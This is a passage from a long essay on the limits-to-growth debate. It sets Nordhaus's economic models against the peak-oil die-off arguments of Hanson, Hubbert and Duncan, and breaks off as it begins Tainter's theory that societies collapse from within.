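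Suppose labour grows at a rate *n*, in step with population, and technology improves at a rate *h*. Land is fixed. Capital grows as fast as output does. Each year people use up a fixed fraction *μ* of the resource that remains, so the amount they use shrinks by *μ* a year. If *G* is the growth of output, then

G = h + ωn − λμ + δG

Solving for *G* and subtracting *n* gives the growth of output per person:

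g = [h − (λ + γ)n − λμ] / (1 − δ)

The two negative terms are the drag. The first arises because a growing population has to share the same land and a limited supply of ore, and the second because the supply of ore shrinks. Living standards rise only if technical progress exceeds both together. With population growing by 1% a year and resource use falling by 0.5%, that means

h > 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

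Nordhaus put the historical rate of technical progress in rich countries at 1 to 2% a year, four to eight times what is needed. The formula gives these results:

| Technical progress per year | Growth of output per person |
|---|---|
| none | −0.31% |
| 0.25% | 0 |
| 0.5% | +0.31% |
| 1% | +0.94% |
| 2% | +2.19% |

Progress has slowed since he wrote. It has been below 1% a year in most rich countries since the mid-2000s, and around 0.5% in some, but even 0.5% is twice the threshold. The threshold has fallen a little, because world population now grows by less than 1% a year. If population stopped growing, the threshold would fall to the 0.05% needed to offset shrinking resource use.

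The size of the resource stock has little effect on how much progress is required. Using up 0.5% of what remains each year means starting with 200 years' worth at the current rate of use, slightly less than World3 has in 1970. Doubling that stock lowers the required progress only from 0.25% to 0.225%. Doubling the stock in World3 did not prevent collapse, so the two models give similar results on this point. They differ in *h*, which is zero in World3 apart from the one-off improvements that the modellers switched on by hand. Other researchers later added steady progress to World3.

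One of Nordhaus's simplifications favours his side. Resource use in his model starts falling immediately, while in World3 it keeps rising for decades. In the real world, the use of materials has risen nearly every year. Extra use raises output for the time being but leaves less for later. If the world waited until only 50 years' worth remained, resource use would have to fall by 2% a year, and the threshold would rise a good deal, to 0.4%, though it would still be below the historical rate.

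Nordhaus also estimated the drag from each source separately. For each resource, he compared expected output under actual supplies with what output would be if the resource were unlimited at current prices. He estimated that from 1980 to 2050 scarce energy would lower annual growth by 0.155 percentage points, land by 0.052, local pollution by 0.044, and greenhouse warming and non-fuel minerals by 0.029 each. Together they would cut growth in output per person by 0.31 points, from 1.6% to 1.29% a year. This matches the 0.31% decline in the first row of the table, but partly by luck, since the formula ignores pollution. He called the figures extremely tentative, and they leave out deforestation, plagues and the loss of species.

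### Essential inputs and the four lethal conditions

Without any technical progress, living standards in Nordhaus's formula halve in about 220 years, a far slower decline than the crash in World3. A much worse outcome requires some input that the economy cannot replace. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, users need the inputs in fixed proportions whatever the price. Nordhaus's formula assumes an elasticity of 1.

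The table describes a hypothetical economy whose only inputs are capital and ore, with ore earning a tenth of all income. It shows how much more capital the economy needs to keep output constant as it uses less ore.

| Ore use falls to | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 8% more capital | 12.5% more |
| one fifth | 20% more | 80% more |
| one tenth | 29% more | no amount is enough |

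The two columns are similar at first but then diverge sharply. With an elasticity of 0.5, ore's share of income rises from a tenth to a fifth when its use halves, and to a half when its use falls to a fifth. With an elasticity of 1, it stays at a tenth. In *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (1979), edited by the economist V. Kerry Smith, Joseph Stiglitz warned against judging from current conditions, since substitution that is easy while a resource is plentiful may become hard once it is scarce. Substitution can also become easier if a shortage pushes industry into a completely different technology.

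Nordhaus calls an input essential if its elasticity of substitution is below 1, so that each unit of output needs some minimum amount of it. Stiglitz uses the word more loosely, for any input without which nothing can be produced. Nordhaus lists four "lethal conditions", each of which leads to stagnation or decline unless technology improves in the right direction.

- **Essential natural resources.** The resource's share of income climbs towards 100%, and eventually output shrinks as fast as resource use does.
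- **Essential land.** If food cannot be grown without a minimum amount of land, total output stops growing, and output per person falls as fast as population rises.
- **Malthusian population.** If people have more children whenever incomes rise, wages return to subsistence. If resources are essential too, the number of people who can live at subsistence shrinks towards zero.
- **Essential pollution.** Suppose each unit of output releases *v* units of a pollutant, nature removes a fraction *a* of the accumulated stock each year, and disaster follows if the stock passes *P\**. Output can then never stay above aP\*/v.

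Nordhaus illustrated the pollution limit with carbon dioxide, assuming for the sake of argument that doubling its concentration would be catastrophic. A doubling meant about 600 billion extra tons of carbon in the air. If carbon stays there for about 120 years, nature would remove 5 billion of those tons a year. Since only two thirds of emissions end up in the atmosphere, the world could emit 7.5 billion tons a year without exceeding the limit. It emitted about 6 billion in 1992, so the world economy could have grown by only a quarter if there were no way to reduce carbon per unit of output. Fossil fuels now release about 10 billion tons a year.

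According to Nordhaus, all four lethal conditions hold in World3, so he was unimpressed by its experiments with more ore or higher yields, which left them all in place. But he did not claim to have shown that the conditions are false in the real world. He wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had said the pessimistic scenario could not happen, and that "a price system can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it." He concluded that the question is empirical and depends on how easily people can substitute and how fast the right kinds of technology improve.

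Robert Solow, the MIT economist who developed the standard theory of growth, had made the same distinction in a December 1973 lecture. He argued that exhausting natural resources would not be catastrophic if other inputs could easily replace them, but that catastrophe would be unavoidable if output per unit of resources had a ceiling not far above its level at the time.

Prices give some evidence about which case applies. Nordhaus compared resource prices with American wages from 1870 to 1989. Relative to wages, oil and coal prices fell by a factor of five or more between 1880 and 1970, and copper, iron ore, lead and zinc prices fell by 1.6 to 2.4% a year over the century. Even farmland prices fell, by 0.8% a year after 1890. Timber was the exception, rising 1.5% a year from 1910. Most of the declines stopped around 1970. In a comment published with the paper, Robert Stavins added that theory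 predicts a U-shaped path for such prices, which fall while new deposits are easy to find and rise later. The fall in metal prices over that century is therefore weaker evidence about the next one.

### Forrester's answer

The economists' early criticism was less careful. Nordhaus (1973) complained in *World dynamics* that none of the 43 variables or 22 non-linear relationships in Forrester's World2 came from data. He plotted birth rates against income for several countries beside the relationship he took Forrester to be assuming, and the two looked nothing alike.

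Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that Nordhaus had taken one relationship out of the model. It gave the effect of a higher material standard of living on births with food, crowding and pollution held constant, whereas in the real countries these had all changed together. When they ran the complete model, its birth rates moved with income roughly as the real ones did. The chemist Ugo Bardi tells this story from the limits side in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). He thinks the *Economic Journal*, which had published the attack, probably refused to print the reply, so that few economists saw it. Myrtveit reexamined the exchange in *The World Model Controversy* (2005) and, Bardi reports, agreed with Forrester.

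Forrester and his colleagues were right about the birth rates, since nobody can test a relationship that holds three things constant against data in which all three vary. But their answer does not address the models' lack of technical progress. In 1992 Nordhaus did not repeat the charge that the models contained no data, and he acknowledged that the MIT team had fitted some equations to data and documented its model unusually well. He kept his objections about substitution and technology, which had always been stronger.

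Delays in recognising problems were central to the behaviour of the MIT team's model, but its critics rarely addressed them. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), a survey of the dispute, noted that many critics relied on people to adapt once a problem became bad enough, without explaining why they could ignore the delay in recognising it.

### Can capital replace resources?

In Nordhaus's model, if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 1.94% a year while ore use falls by 0.5%. Output per ton of ore must therefore rise by about 2.4% a year, which is elevenfold in a century and roughly 200,000-fold in five centuries. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist at Vanderbilt University, thought that the laws of physics ruled out such increases.

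His argument starts from thermodynamics. Burning a lump of coal conserves its energy but spreads it out as lukewarm heat, which can never do the same work again. All production uses up concentrated energy and ordered matter in this way. He concluded that any use of resources on luxuries means fewer lives in the future, and he thought iron should go into ploughs and harrows, not even into tractors.

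Nordhaus estimated the drag from this at zero. The world's usable energy lies in fuels that have owners and prices, so he had already counted it under energy. He also quoted Georgescu-Roegen's own observation that the earth's entire stock of natural resources is worth no more than a few days of sunlight. This is a good answer on energy, as long as people can build enough equipment to capture the sunlight, but a weaker one on materials, which sunlight does not supply.

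Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, criticised the idea that capital and labour can substitute for resources. People use capital and labour to turn resources into products, so he argued that they usually complement resources rather than replace them. A second sawmill is no use without trees. He wrote that under the economists' equation, a cook could bake a bigger cake without more flour by stirring faster in a bigger bowl. His essay *Economics for a Full World* (2015), on Resilience, adds that economists developed their assumptions in a nearly empty world and still apply them to a full one.

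Lighting is an example of both the savings that technology can bring and their limits. Replacing incandescent bulbs with LEDs saved most of the electricity the bulbs used, through ingenuity rather than more coal. But a good LED already turns about half of its electricity into light, so even a perfect one would still use about half as much.

In 1997 the journal *Ecological Economics* published Daly's criticism and invited Solow and Stiglitz to respond (Costanza 1997, *Answering Georgescu-Roegen*). Stiglitz shared the worry about waste but thought Daly misunderstood what such models are for (Stiglitz 1997, *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*). He had already set out their scope in 1979. He wrote that endless exponential growth is obviously impossible, because the mass of people would eventually exceed the mass of the earth, but that he was not concerned with problems that distant, including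 those from thermodynamics. A later history of the dispute, *Natural resources in the theory of production*, concludes that neither side proved its claim.

The two sides disagree less once the period is specified. The equation gives an unbelievable number over five centuries, but an elevenfold rise over one century is more plausible, especially since growth includes better vaccines and software as well as more steel. This weakens the case made by Meadows and colleagues, who predicted a collapse within a hundred years.

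### Pollution has no owner

The argument from prices is much weaker where nobody owns the resource. Air has no price, so no price rises as carbon dioxide builds up in it. Stavins pointed out that, contrary to the usual expectation, renewable resources can be at greater risk than nonrenewable ones. Oil and copper have owners who gain by conserving them, while fish, forests and wild species often have none. Some species also need a minimum population to survive. Once hunters had shot enough passenger pigeons, deaths exceeded births and the species died out. Stavins thought this was the one kind of case in which overshoot and collapse might happen.

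Economic growth helps reduce some kinds of pollution. Beckerman, thinking mainly of clean water and sanitation in poor countries, argued that the surest way for most countries to get a decent environment is to become rich. Stavins wrote that most air and water pollution rises as countries industrialise and falls once they can afford to clean up. But carbon dioxide emissions, in the evidence available then, only rose with income.

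Nordhaus accepted that governments would have to put a price on such damage, and listed the lack of political will to do so as one of the most likely limits to growth. He also thought the right price was low, at most $5 to $10 per ton of carbon. Martin Weitzman, commenting on the same paper, warned that cleanup spending understates the real burden, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Tripling the drag from local pollution raises the total drag from 0.31 to about 0.4 points a year, which Weitzman agreed would not reverse the conclusion. A climate threshold would reverse it, because it would limit output however small the yearly drag had been.

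### The economists' case today

The blogger eoinaldo restated the economists' case in 2026 in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, arguing that the model's assumptions produced its collapse and that different assumptions would have produced a different result. Weitzman once estimated that technical progress was perhaps 40 times larger than the adjustment needed for the depletion of exhaustible resources. Nordhaus's formula gives 20 to 40 times for depletion alone. Economists also drew a policy rule from the dispute, that a country using up its oil or ore should invest the proceeds in machines, buildings and other lasting capital so that later generations inherit something of equal value.

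Eoinaldo concedes that the economists concentrated on ore and paid too little attention to the scenario in which pollution ends growth. *The Limits to Growth* had projected 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. Solow continued to think the book mostly lacked substance, but he later allowed that resource-intensive growth in China and India might have changed the situation.

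The division between economists and critics of growth has also become less clear. An article in *The Guardian* that called economic growth a doomed strategy prompted the 2026 essay, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz was one of the article's signatories.

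## The die-off argument of Jay Hanson and the peak-oil writers

Nordhaus's formula treats natural resources as one input among several, with an exponent of only 0.1. Jay Hanson thought this kind of reasoning was the economists' central mistake. He argued that people can make almost anything else if they have enough energy, but nothing can replace energy, so a lasting fall in the supply of oil would end industrial society and kill much of its population. Hanson and his allies used "collapse" and "die-off" to mean this fall in population.

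### Jay Hanson and dieoff.org

Hanson was a programmer who made enough money from software and electronics to retire early in Hawaii. In an interview, Meredith's *Jay Hanson* (2003), he said he began trying to stop developers from spoiling the island around 1990. He joined environmental groups, sat on the planning commission for a few months, and lost a Republican primary for the County Council by about 60 votes. He came away from politics feeling that people did not want what they said they wanted, and he spent the next ten years reading philosophy, economics, energy analysis and evolutionary psychology.

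Jay Hanson set up dieoff.org in the mid-1990s, according to Resilience's *Is the United States drifting toward “war socialism”?* (2009). He chose the name to shock people, according to Resource Insights' *Is Jay Hanson's struggle our struggle?* (2005). The site carried Hanson's essays alongside other people's work, including Catton on carrying capacity and "The End of Cheap Oil", a 1998 *Scientific American* article by the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère. Hanson also ran a series of mailing lists. Richard Heinberg said his book *The Party's Over* (2003), which introduced many readers to peak oil, relied heavily on one of them, Brain Food, according to Resilience's *Jay Hanson Dies in Diving Accident* (2019). Hanson died on a diving trip in Indonesia in 2019. Resilience's headline called his death an accident, but according to a correction in Peak Oil Barrel's *Open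 Thread Non-Petroleum, April 10, 2019* (2019), he fell ill after a dive and died that night.

### The chain of reasoning

Hanson's *Thermodynamics and the Sustainability of Food Production* (1996), which is about two pages long, already contains most of the argument. The argument, including the part about human nature that he added later, is as follows.

1. Modern farming depends on fossil energy, so the present population does too.
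2. World oil output will soon peak and then fall.
3. Each new barrel takes more energy to extract than the last, so the energy left for other uses falls faster than output.
4. Every alternative needs oil to build and run it, so none can replace oil in time.
5. Evolution made people compete for energy and offspring, so they will not choose restraint.
6. Population therefore falls to roughly what the land could feed before fossil fuels.

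In 1996 Hanson wrote that billions could die in the coming century. Seven years later he told Meredith that the crash was "a scientific certainty", guessed that half of humanity might die by 2100, and immediately added that he had no idea. He expected the economy to fail soon after oil production peaked, before the oil ran out. The great powers would then fight over what remained, and deliveries of food and water would break down.

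The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be close to certain only if each premise is. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five held would be 33%.

### How much energy food needs

Fossil energy made the present population possible. About half the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and tractors, pumps and lorries mostly burn diesel. Manufacturers make nitrogen fertiliser mainly from natural gas, or from coal in China, although Hanson called fertiliser oil-based. Making it uses only about 2% of the world's energy.

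A calculation in Hanson's *America 2.0* (2009) further weakens the first link. An adult needs about 3,000 calories of food a day. Hanson allowed 36,000 calories of energy a day to supply this, including ten to grow and process each calorie of food and 3,000 for delivery. The average American used 231,008 calories of energy a day in 2006, so food needed less than a sixth of the total.

Hanson concluded that the market wastes the rest. He proposed that the government deliver necessities directly and pay most working Americans to stay at home. But if his figures are right, the United States could lose four fifths of its energy and still feed everyone, as long as food came first. A famine would then come from a failure to share the energy, or from rich countries outbidding poor ones for it. Either could happen, but neither follows from thermodynamics.

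### Hubbert's curve

The second link comes from the geophysicist M. King Hubbert, who introduced the idea of peak oil in 1956, as Ingebritsen and Manga (2023), in *M. King Hubbert*, recall. Hubbert reasoned that output from any oil region starts at zero and must end at zero, and that the area under the curve equals all the oil that people will ever recover there. He drew his first curves by hand and later used the logistic equation,

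dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/U)

which is Verhulst's population equation with new letters. *Q* is the oil extracted so far, *U* the total that people will ever extract, and *k* the growth rate of extraction in the early years. Annual output is dQ/dt. It peaks when half the oil is gone, at kU/4 barrels a year, and the time left until the peak is

t = ln(U/Q − 1)/k

Suppose *U* is 2,000 billion barrels, people have used 1,000 billion, and *k* is 6%. Half is gone, so output is at its peak. If *U* is really 4,000 billion, the peak is ln 3/0.06 ≈ 18 years away. The extra 2,000 billion barrels are twice as much as people have ever used, but the logarithm keeps the delay short, as it did for chromium. Peak-oil writers could therefore reasonably say that disputes about the size of reserves mattered less than optimists thought.

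However, the two cases differ in current output as well as in *U*. With *k* at 6%, the smaller total implies that the world is now producing 30 billion barrels a year, and the larger total implies 45 billion. Current output is known, so at most one of these can be right. Cumulative production reached 1,000 billion barrels in about 2005, when the world was producing roughly 30 billion a year. For a total of 4,000 billion to match that, *k* has to be 4%, and the peak then comes after 27 years instead of 18.

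Both curves fit 2005 exactly, but for 2025 the smaller total gives an output of 21 billion barrels and the larger gives 39 billion. Actual supply was about 39 billion, although that figure includes biofuels and liquids from natural gas. The match does not show that the true total is 4,000 billion, since many other curves pass through the same points. Output before a peak contains little information about *U*, so the forecaster has to get *U* from another source.

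### The forecasts and actual output

Hubbert's famous success was his forecast of U.S. oil production, which Deming (2023) describes in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. Hubbert thought that Americans would eventually extract 150 billion barrels, which put the peak in 1965. He also calculated a curve for 200 billion barrels, which put it in 1970. Output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, and fell to 1.8 billion by 2008.

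Then companies learned to extract oil from shale by drilling sideways and fracturing the rock with high-pressure water. U.S. output passed its 1970 peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than six times the amount on Hubbert's higher curve for that year. By 2021 Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels in total, and in 2024 they extracted about 4.8 billion.

Hubbert had seen this happen on a smaller scale. His 1956 paper included Illinois, where output peaked, fell, and then rose to a second peak about four times as high after prospectors began using the seismograph in 1937. He had also written repeatedly that a production curve can have several peaks. Deming, who harshly criticizes Hubbert's politics as well as his method, concludes that a forecast from a single curve was never valid. That goes a little far, since the curve described American output well for nearly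 forty years. It reflected what the industry could produce with the methods of the time, so it failed when those methods changed.

Forecasts of the world peak did worse.

| Forecast | Predicted peak in world output |
|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1974 | About 1995 |
| World Resources Institute, 1996, quoted by Hanson | Between 2000 and 2018 |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Soon after 2000 |
| Analysts cited by Meredith, 2003 | Between 2003 and about 2010 |

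World oil supply was about 68 million barrels a day in the mid-1990s. The International Energy Agency's annual estimates, reported by 崔 (2026) in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, imply about 106.3 million in 2025.

The geologists were closer to the truth about conventional oil, the kind they were counting. Popular Science's *The Oracle of Oil* notes that after 2006 all the growth in world output came from unconventional sources, such as tar sands, biofuels and shale. Campbell and Laherrère had expected conventional oil to falter around then, and it did. But they underestimated how much companies would produce from unconventional sources once the price rose, the mistake the economists had warned against.

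World oil output did fall sharply in 2026, because of a war. The Gulf's exports collapsed after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February. From March to September the world produced on average 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, a loss of about 7.5%, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Consumption fell by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter and 3.8 million in the third. Stocks covered part of the remaining shortfall, and were still 462 million barrels below their pre-war level after a partial recovery in October. By then supply was back to 105.4 million barrels a day, although BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) mentions continued attacks on shipping. The agency expects a record 108.1 million in 2027.

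The war caused the oil shortage, the reverse of the sequence Hanson expected, but the episode still bears on his argument. A decline of 2% a year would take nearly four years to remove as much oil as the war removed within weeks. Industrial society survived that loss, though prices were high and a diesel shortage had not ended by November. But people could hope that the Gulf would reopen. In a permanent decline they could not expect the supply to recover, and stocks would eventually run out.

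### Net energy

It takes energy to get energy. EROI, or energy returned on energy invested, is the energy that a source delivers divided by the energy people spend to get it. The fraction left over for everything else is

net energy = 1 − 1/EROI

| EROI | Share left for other uses | Gross energy needed to deliver 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
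| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.1 | 9% | 1,100 |

Peak-oil writers call the steep loss of net energy at low EROI the net energy cliff. A fall in EROI from 50 to 10 cuts the share of gross energy left for other uses by only eight percentage points, so for a long time nobody notices. A fall from 5 to 2 cuts it by thirty. Any fall in output adds to the loss: if output drops by 30% while EROI drops from 20 to 5, net energy falls by 41%, from 95 units to 56 for every 100 units of original output. Hanson was right that net energy falls faster than gross energy when EROI is falling.

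Hanson used a motor scooter to explain what happens when getting fuel takes more energy than the fuel supplies. If the scooter's tank holds five gallons and the nearest filling station is six gallons away, the owner is out of fuel for good, whatever the price. This limit applies to all energy sources taken together, but not to any single source. For most of the twentieth century, power stations burned about three units of coal for each unit of electricity, because electricity is more useful than coal. Similarly, a company could profitably use cheap gas or sunlight to produce jet fuel containing the same amount of energy.

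The data do not show the world near the net energy cliff either. Hanson wrote in 2009 that American oil had returned about 100 units of energy for each unit used to produce it in the 1930s and 25 in the 1970s, and that the ratio would be one to one within a couple of years. American oil output more than doubled over the next decade. Published estimates of the ratio for conventional oil and gas at the wellhead are now mostly between 10 and 20, and those for tar sands are closer to 4. If the energy used in refining and transport is included, the ratio for petrol and diesel is below 10.

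For a solar panel or a wind turbine, EROI is its working life divided by the time it takes to generate the energy used to make it. A panel that lasts 30 years and generates that energy in one to two years has an EROI of 15 to 30. Estimates for onshore wind are typically around 20. Some researchers get much lower figures, especially for solar, when they include batteries, spare capacity and extra power lines, but researchers disagree about how much of this to include. However, an electric car needs only about a third as much energy as a petrol car to go the same distance, so a unit of electricity replaces about three units of oil.

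### Can a substitute grow fast enough?

Hanson's objection that every alternative depends on oil is partly confused. Lorries and excavators do burn diesel to mine the silicon and copper in a solar panel, but the panel's EROI already includes that diesel. If the panel returns fifteen times the energy used to make it, society can spare the energy for the diesel, or replace it.

The better objection is about time. *Energy and Human Evolution*, a mid-1990s essay that dieoff.org carried and Resilience republished in 2005, argued that a replacement for fossil fuels must be cheap, abundant and ready for use worldwide at short notice. It found none, dismissed photovoltaic panels as too inefficient, and concluded that the collapse of the human population "cannot be more than a few years away".

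Replacing a declining fuel takes energy up front, when energy is scarce. Suppose supply falls by 2% a year and the replacement takes four years to produce as much energy as was used to build it. Each year, builders then need 4 × 2%, or 8%, of the whole energy supply to fill the gap, on top of the 2% already lost. If the replacement takes only a year and a half, they need 3%. This is a trap for a society that waits until the decline has begun and then relies on technology that is slow to return the energy invested in it. The danger is much smaller when that time is short.

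Solar panels have since become more than 90% cheaper, and wind and sunlight supplied about 15% of the world's electricity in 2024. Xinhua reports that the International Energy Agency now names electrification among the reasons demand for road fuel is recovering slowly from the war. The essay was therefore wrong that no candidate existed, but right that replacement is slow. Fossil fuels still supply about four fifths of the world's energy, and so far wind and solar have mostly added to them.

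### Duncan's Olduvai theory

The electrical engineer Richard Duncan turned the die-off argument into a forecast with dates. He named it the Olduvai theory, after the Tanzanian gorge famous for its Stone Age tools. *The Olduvai Theory* (Duncan 2005) defines *e* as the world's energy production divided by its population. It dates industrial civilisation from the year when *e* first reached 30% of its peak to the year when *e* falls back to that level. Duncan put these years at 1930 and about 2030.

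The theory had four postulates: world energy production stopped growing exponentially in 1970, energy per person would not grow between 1979 and about 2008, it would then fall steeply, and population would follow. Population would drop from a peak of 6.9 billion in 2015 to 5.26 billion in 2027 and 2 billion in 2050. Power cuts would be the immediate cause. Duncan thought indebted countries could never raise the $15.3 trillion that the energy industry needed by 2030, so electricity grids would fail one after another and stay down.

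Duncan's data supported the plateau. Between 1979 and 2003, energy production and population both grew by 1.5% a year, so energy production per person (*e*) did not change. But a plateau need not lead to a decline. As China industrialised, energy use per person rose, and by the early 2020s it was about 15 to 20% above its 2003 level. It dipped in the recession of 2009 and the pandemic of 2020 and recovered both times. The world now has more than 8 billion people, compared with about 5.5 billion on Duncan's curve. It also invests more than $3 trillion a year in energy. At that rate, even after adjusting for inflation, it takes about nine years to invest the sum Duncan thought impossible.

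In the later version of *The Olduvai Theory*, written around 2009, Duncan said that the standard of living in the rich countries had peaked in 2005 and was falling. Their energy use per person has fallen since then, but their incomes have kept rising because they use energy more efficiently and import more goods made with energy used elsewhere. Duncan measured civilisation by energy use per person, so his measure treats gains in efficiency as decline.

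Hubbert himself did not think collapse was inevitable, and he thought a society running on sunlight could last. He sketched three courses for energy use per person: staying high indefinitely, declining in an orderly way to a medium level, and falling back to the level of agrarian societies. Duncan ruled out the first because of the plateau.

### The maximum power argument

Hanson believed that other peak-oil writers had missed the harder part of the problem, which was that people would not adopt a technical solution even if one existed, because of how they evolved. Hanson's *Overshoot Loop* (2013) bases this claim on the maximum power principle of Alfred Lotka and the ecologist Howard Odum, which holds that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more energy than their rivals, because they have more energy for survival and reproduction.

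Hanson derived a cycle from this. Groups grow as fast as they can, because a group that limits itself will lose to a neighbour that does not. They overshoot their resources. The weakest members suffer first, factions form and fight, and the losers die or move elsewhere, where the cycle begins again. For most of prehistory there was somewhere else to go, and Hanson thought humans had spread over the earth through these migrations.

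He supported the first step with a fable by the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, in which restraint works only if everyone practises it. Two societies share a small world. One keeps its population well below what its land can feed, and the other breeds without restraint, doubles in twenty years and runs out of food at the first bad harvest. It then attacks its careful neighbours, whom it now outnumbers two to one, and wins.

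This is the best part of the argument, but it does not depend on genes. A country that burns less oil leaves cheaper oil for its rivals, and that would be true even if everyone were rational. This helps explain why governments find it so hard to limit carbon emissions, but it does not show that they never can, since countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer even though the same logic applied.

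Birth rates contradict the biological claim that people are built to turn extra energy into extra children. The countries that use the most energy generally have the smallest families. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and now have between 2 and 2.3, while energy use per person has risen. Natural selection may have shaped people to want sex, status and comfort, but with contraception and schooling, those wants no longer lead people to have as many children as they can.

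Hanson's conclusions changed more than his premises did. In 2003 he said there was nothing anyone could do. In 2009 he offered a six-step political programme, starting with stripping corporations of their constitutional rights. By 2013 he was writing that nothing anyone said or wrote could stop the rush to collapse.

### Dissent inside the movement

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who accepted peak oil. In *Apocalypse, Not* (Hemenway 2010, first published in 2006), the permaculture teacher Toby Hemenway, who had no doubt that oil was running out, listed what a catastrophist must also believe: that price hardly affects demand, that people would rather see civilisation collapse than change their habits, that they cannot save enough oil in time, that alternatives cannot cover the rest, and that society is too fragile to survive big shocks.

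Hemenway's evidence was mostly about prices. World oil output grew by over 6% a year from 1960 to 1973, by 1.5% a year until 1979, and by 0.75% or less after that. New American cars went from 13 miles per gallon in 1973 to 24 in 1981. When Hurricane Katrina briefly pushed up petrol prices by 30% in 2005, Americans cut their petrol use by 6% in two weeks. Hemenway also noted that oil output had followed Hubbert's curve in only 8 of 51 countries, and that some of the decline in American output after 1970 came from limits on offshore drilling and from companies moving to the Middle East.

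Hemenway then calculated how fast oil use would have to fall. If output peaked at 30 billion barrels a year and fell to 12 billion by 2040, its level in 1965, consumption would have to fall by 2.2% a year. (The correct figure is 2.6%.) Oil use fell about that fast after both price shocks of the 1970s, but only for a few years, and nobody has yet sustained such a decline for 35 years. Hemenway expected a worldwide depression and mass unemployment, but he disagreed with Hanson that billions would die, and the evidence since 2006 supports him. Even he was too pessimistic about supply, which has grown by more than a quarter since then.

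Hundreds of readers wrote to tell Hemenway he was naive. In *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (2010), he suggested that they had adopted the oldest story in Western culture, in which a corrupt world ends in disaster and a chosen few start again. He added that the doomers might still be right this time. The origin of their belief may explain why they chose the most extreme of many possible futures, and why the passing of predicted dates did little to change their minds, but it does not settle whether the belief is true.

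### The current defence

The writers who still defend a version of the argument have largely stopped relying on geology. Gail Tverberg, an actuary who writes the blog Our Finite World, thinks the limit is financial. Oil has to be expensive enough for companies to keep drilling and cheap enough for ordinary people to buy. As extraction costs rise, she expects the price companies need to exceed what people can afford. The sign of trouble would then be low prices, with oil left in the ground. Our Finite World's *Today's Energy Predicament* (2020) argues that weak demand is at least as worrying as running out of oil.

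This explains some things that Hubbert's curve does not. On 20 April 2020, during the pandemic, the price of an American oil contract fell below zero. Deming took this as proof that oil was abundant, while Tverberg took it as evidence of how quickly demand can fail. But prices recovered and passed $100 a barrel in 2022. Tverberg's timing has been no better than the geologists'. Our Finite World's *Why EIA, IEA, and Randers’ 2052 Energy Forecasts are Wrong* (2014) predicted that a lack of capital would reduce the output of all fossil fuels "in only a few years". Twelve years later the world was producing more oil, even after the losses from the war.

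Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, came to the subject by teaching a course on energy in 2004. He had expected to find an obvious path to renewable or nuclear power, but Do the Math's *Peak Oil Perspective* (2011) describes how he found difficulties with every option and worryingly little time to solve them. His later writing depends less on oil. In a post on Do the Math, he defines collapse as a drastic and probably chaotic fall in energy and resource use per person, in which population may also plummet. He calls it a "less-than-remote possibility" and says that people must discuss it openly if they want to avoid it. Elsewhere on Do the Math, he asks when humanity's total energy use will peak, since the strain on the planet depends on the number of people multiplied by how much each uses.

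Murphy's version drops the certainty and the dates, so an oil boom cannot refute it. It also no longer supports Hanson's conclusion, because a collapse that is only possible is a reason to build replacements early, while energy is still plentiful. Hanson thought people could never bring themselves to do that.

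## The view that societies fail from within

Hanson thought human genes would keep people from acting in time. Other writers blame the way people organise their societies. They argue that a society's own bureaucracy, quarrelling elites or inequality can weaken it until it falls to a shock it would once have survived. Most of them use "collapse" to mean a loss of social organisation, such as the break-up of a state, which may or may not kill many people.

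Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, doubt that outside shocks are enough to explain collapse. They point out that earthquakes repeatedly destroyed the palaces of Minoan Crete, and the Minoans rebuilt them more splendidly. Rome, Han China and Assyria held off their neighbours for centuries before those neighbours overran them. Something must have changed, though it may only be that the neighbours grew stronger.

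### Tainter and the cost of complexity

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the best-known internal explanation in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). He argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, which he called complexity. Each addition uses energy, even after the problem has gone. People adopt the easiest and most useful solutions first, so later ones bring less benefit for the same effort. Eventually the burden of complexity exceeds its benefits. The society then has no reserves for a bad harvest or an invasion, and many of its subjects may be better off without a central government.

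Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, cite Tainter's account of the Chaco Anasazi, who built great houses with up to 700 rooms in what is now the south-western United States. The Anasazi stopped building and abandoned much of their land after a drought began in 1134, although they had come through equally severe droughts in the previous century. Tainter suggested that population growth had since pushed their economy beyond its limits.

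Tainter's main case was Rome, where the silver content of the denarius fell between the first and third centuries. He took this as a sign that the costs of the army, court and bureaucracy had outgrown the state's income. Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) noted in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* that he never mentioned the depletion of Rome's silver and gold mines in Spain. Either cause would have debased the coins, so we cannot tell from the coins alone which one did.

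Bardi and colleagues tried to turn Tainter's idea into a system dynamics model. The simplest version has a stock of resources, *R*, and an economy, *E*, which grows by using up the resources and wears out at a constant rate:

dR/dt = −aRE

dE/dt = aRE − bE

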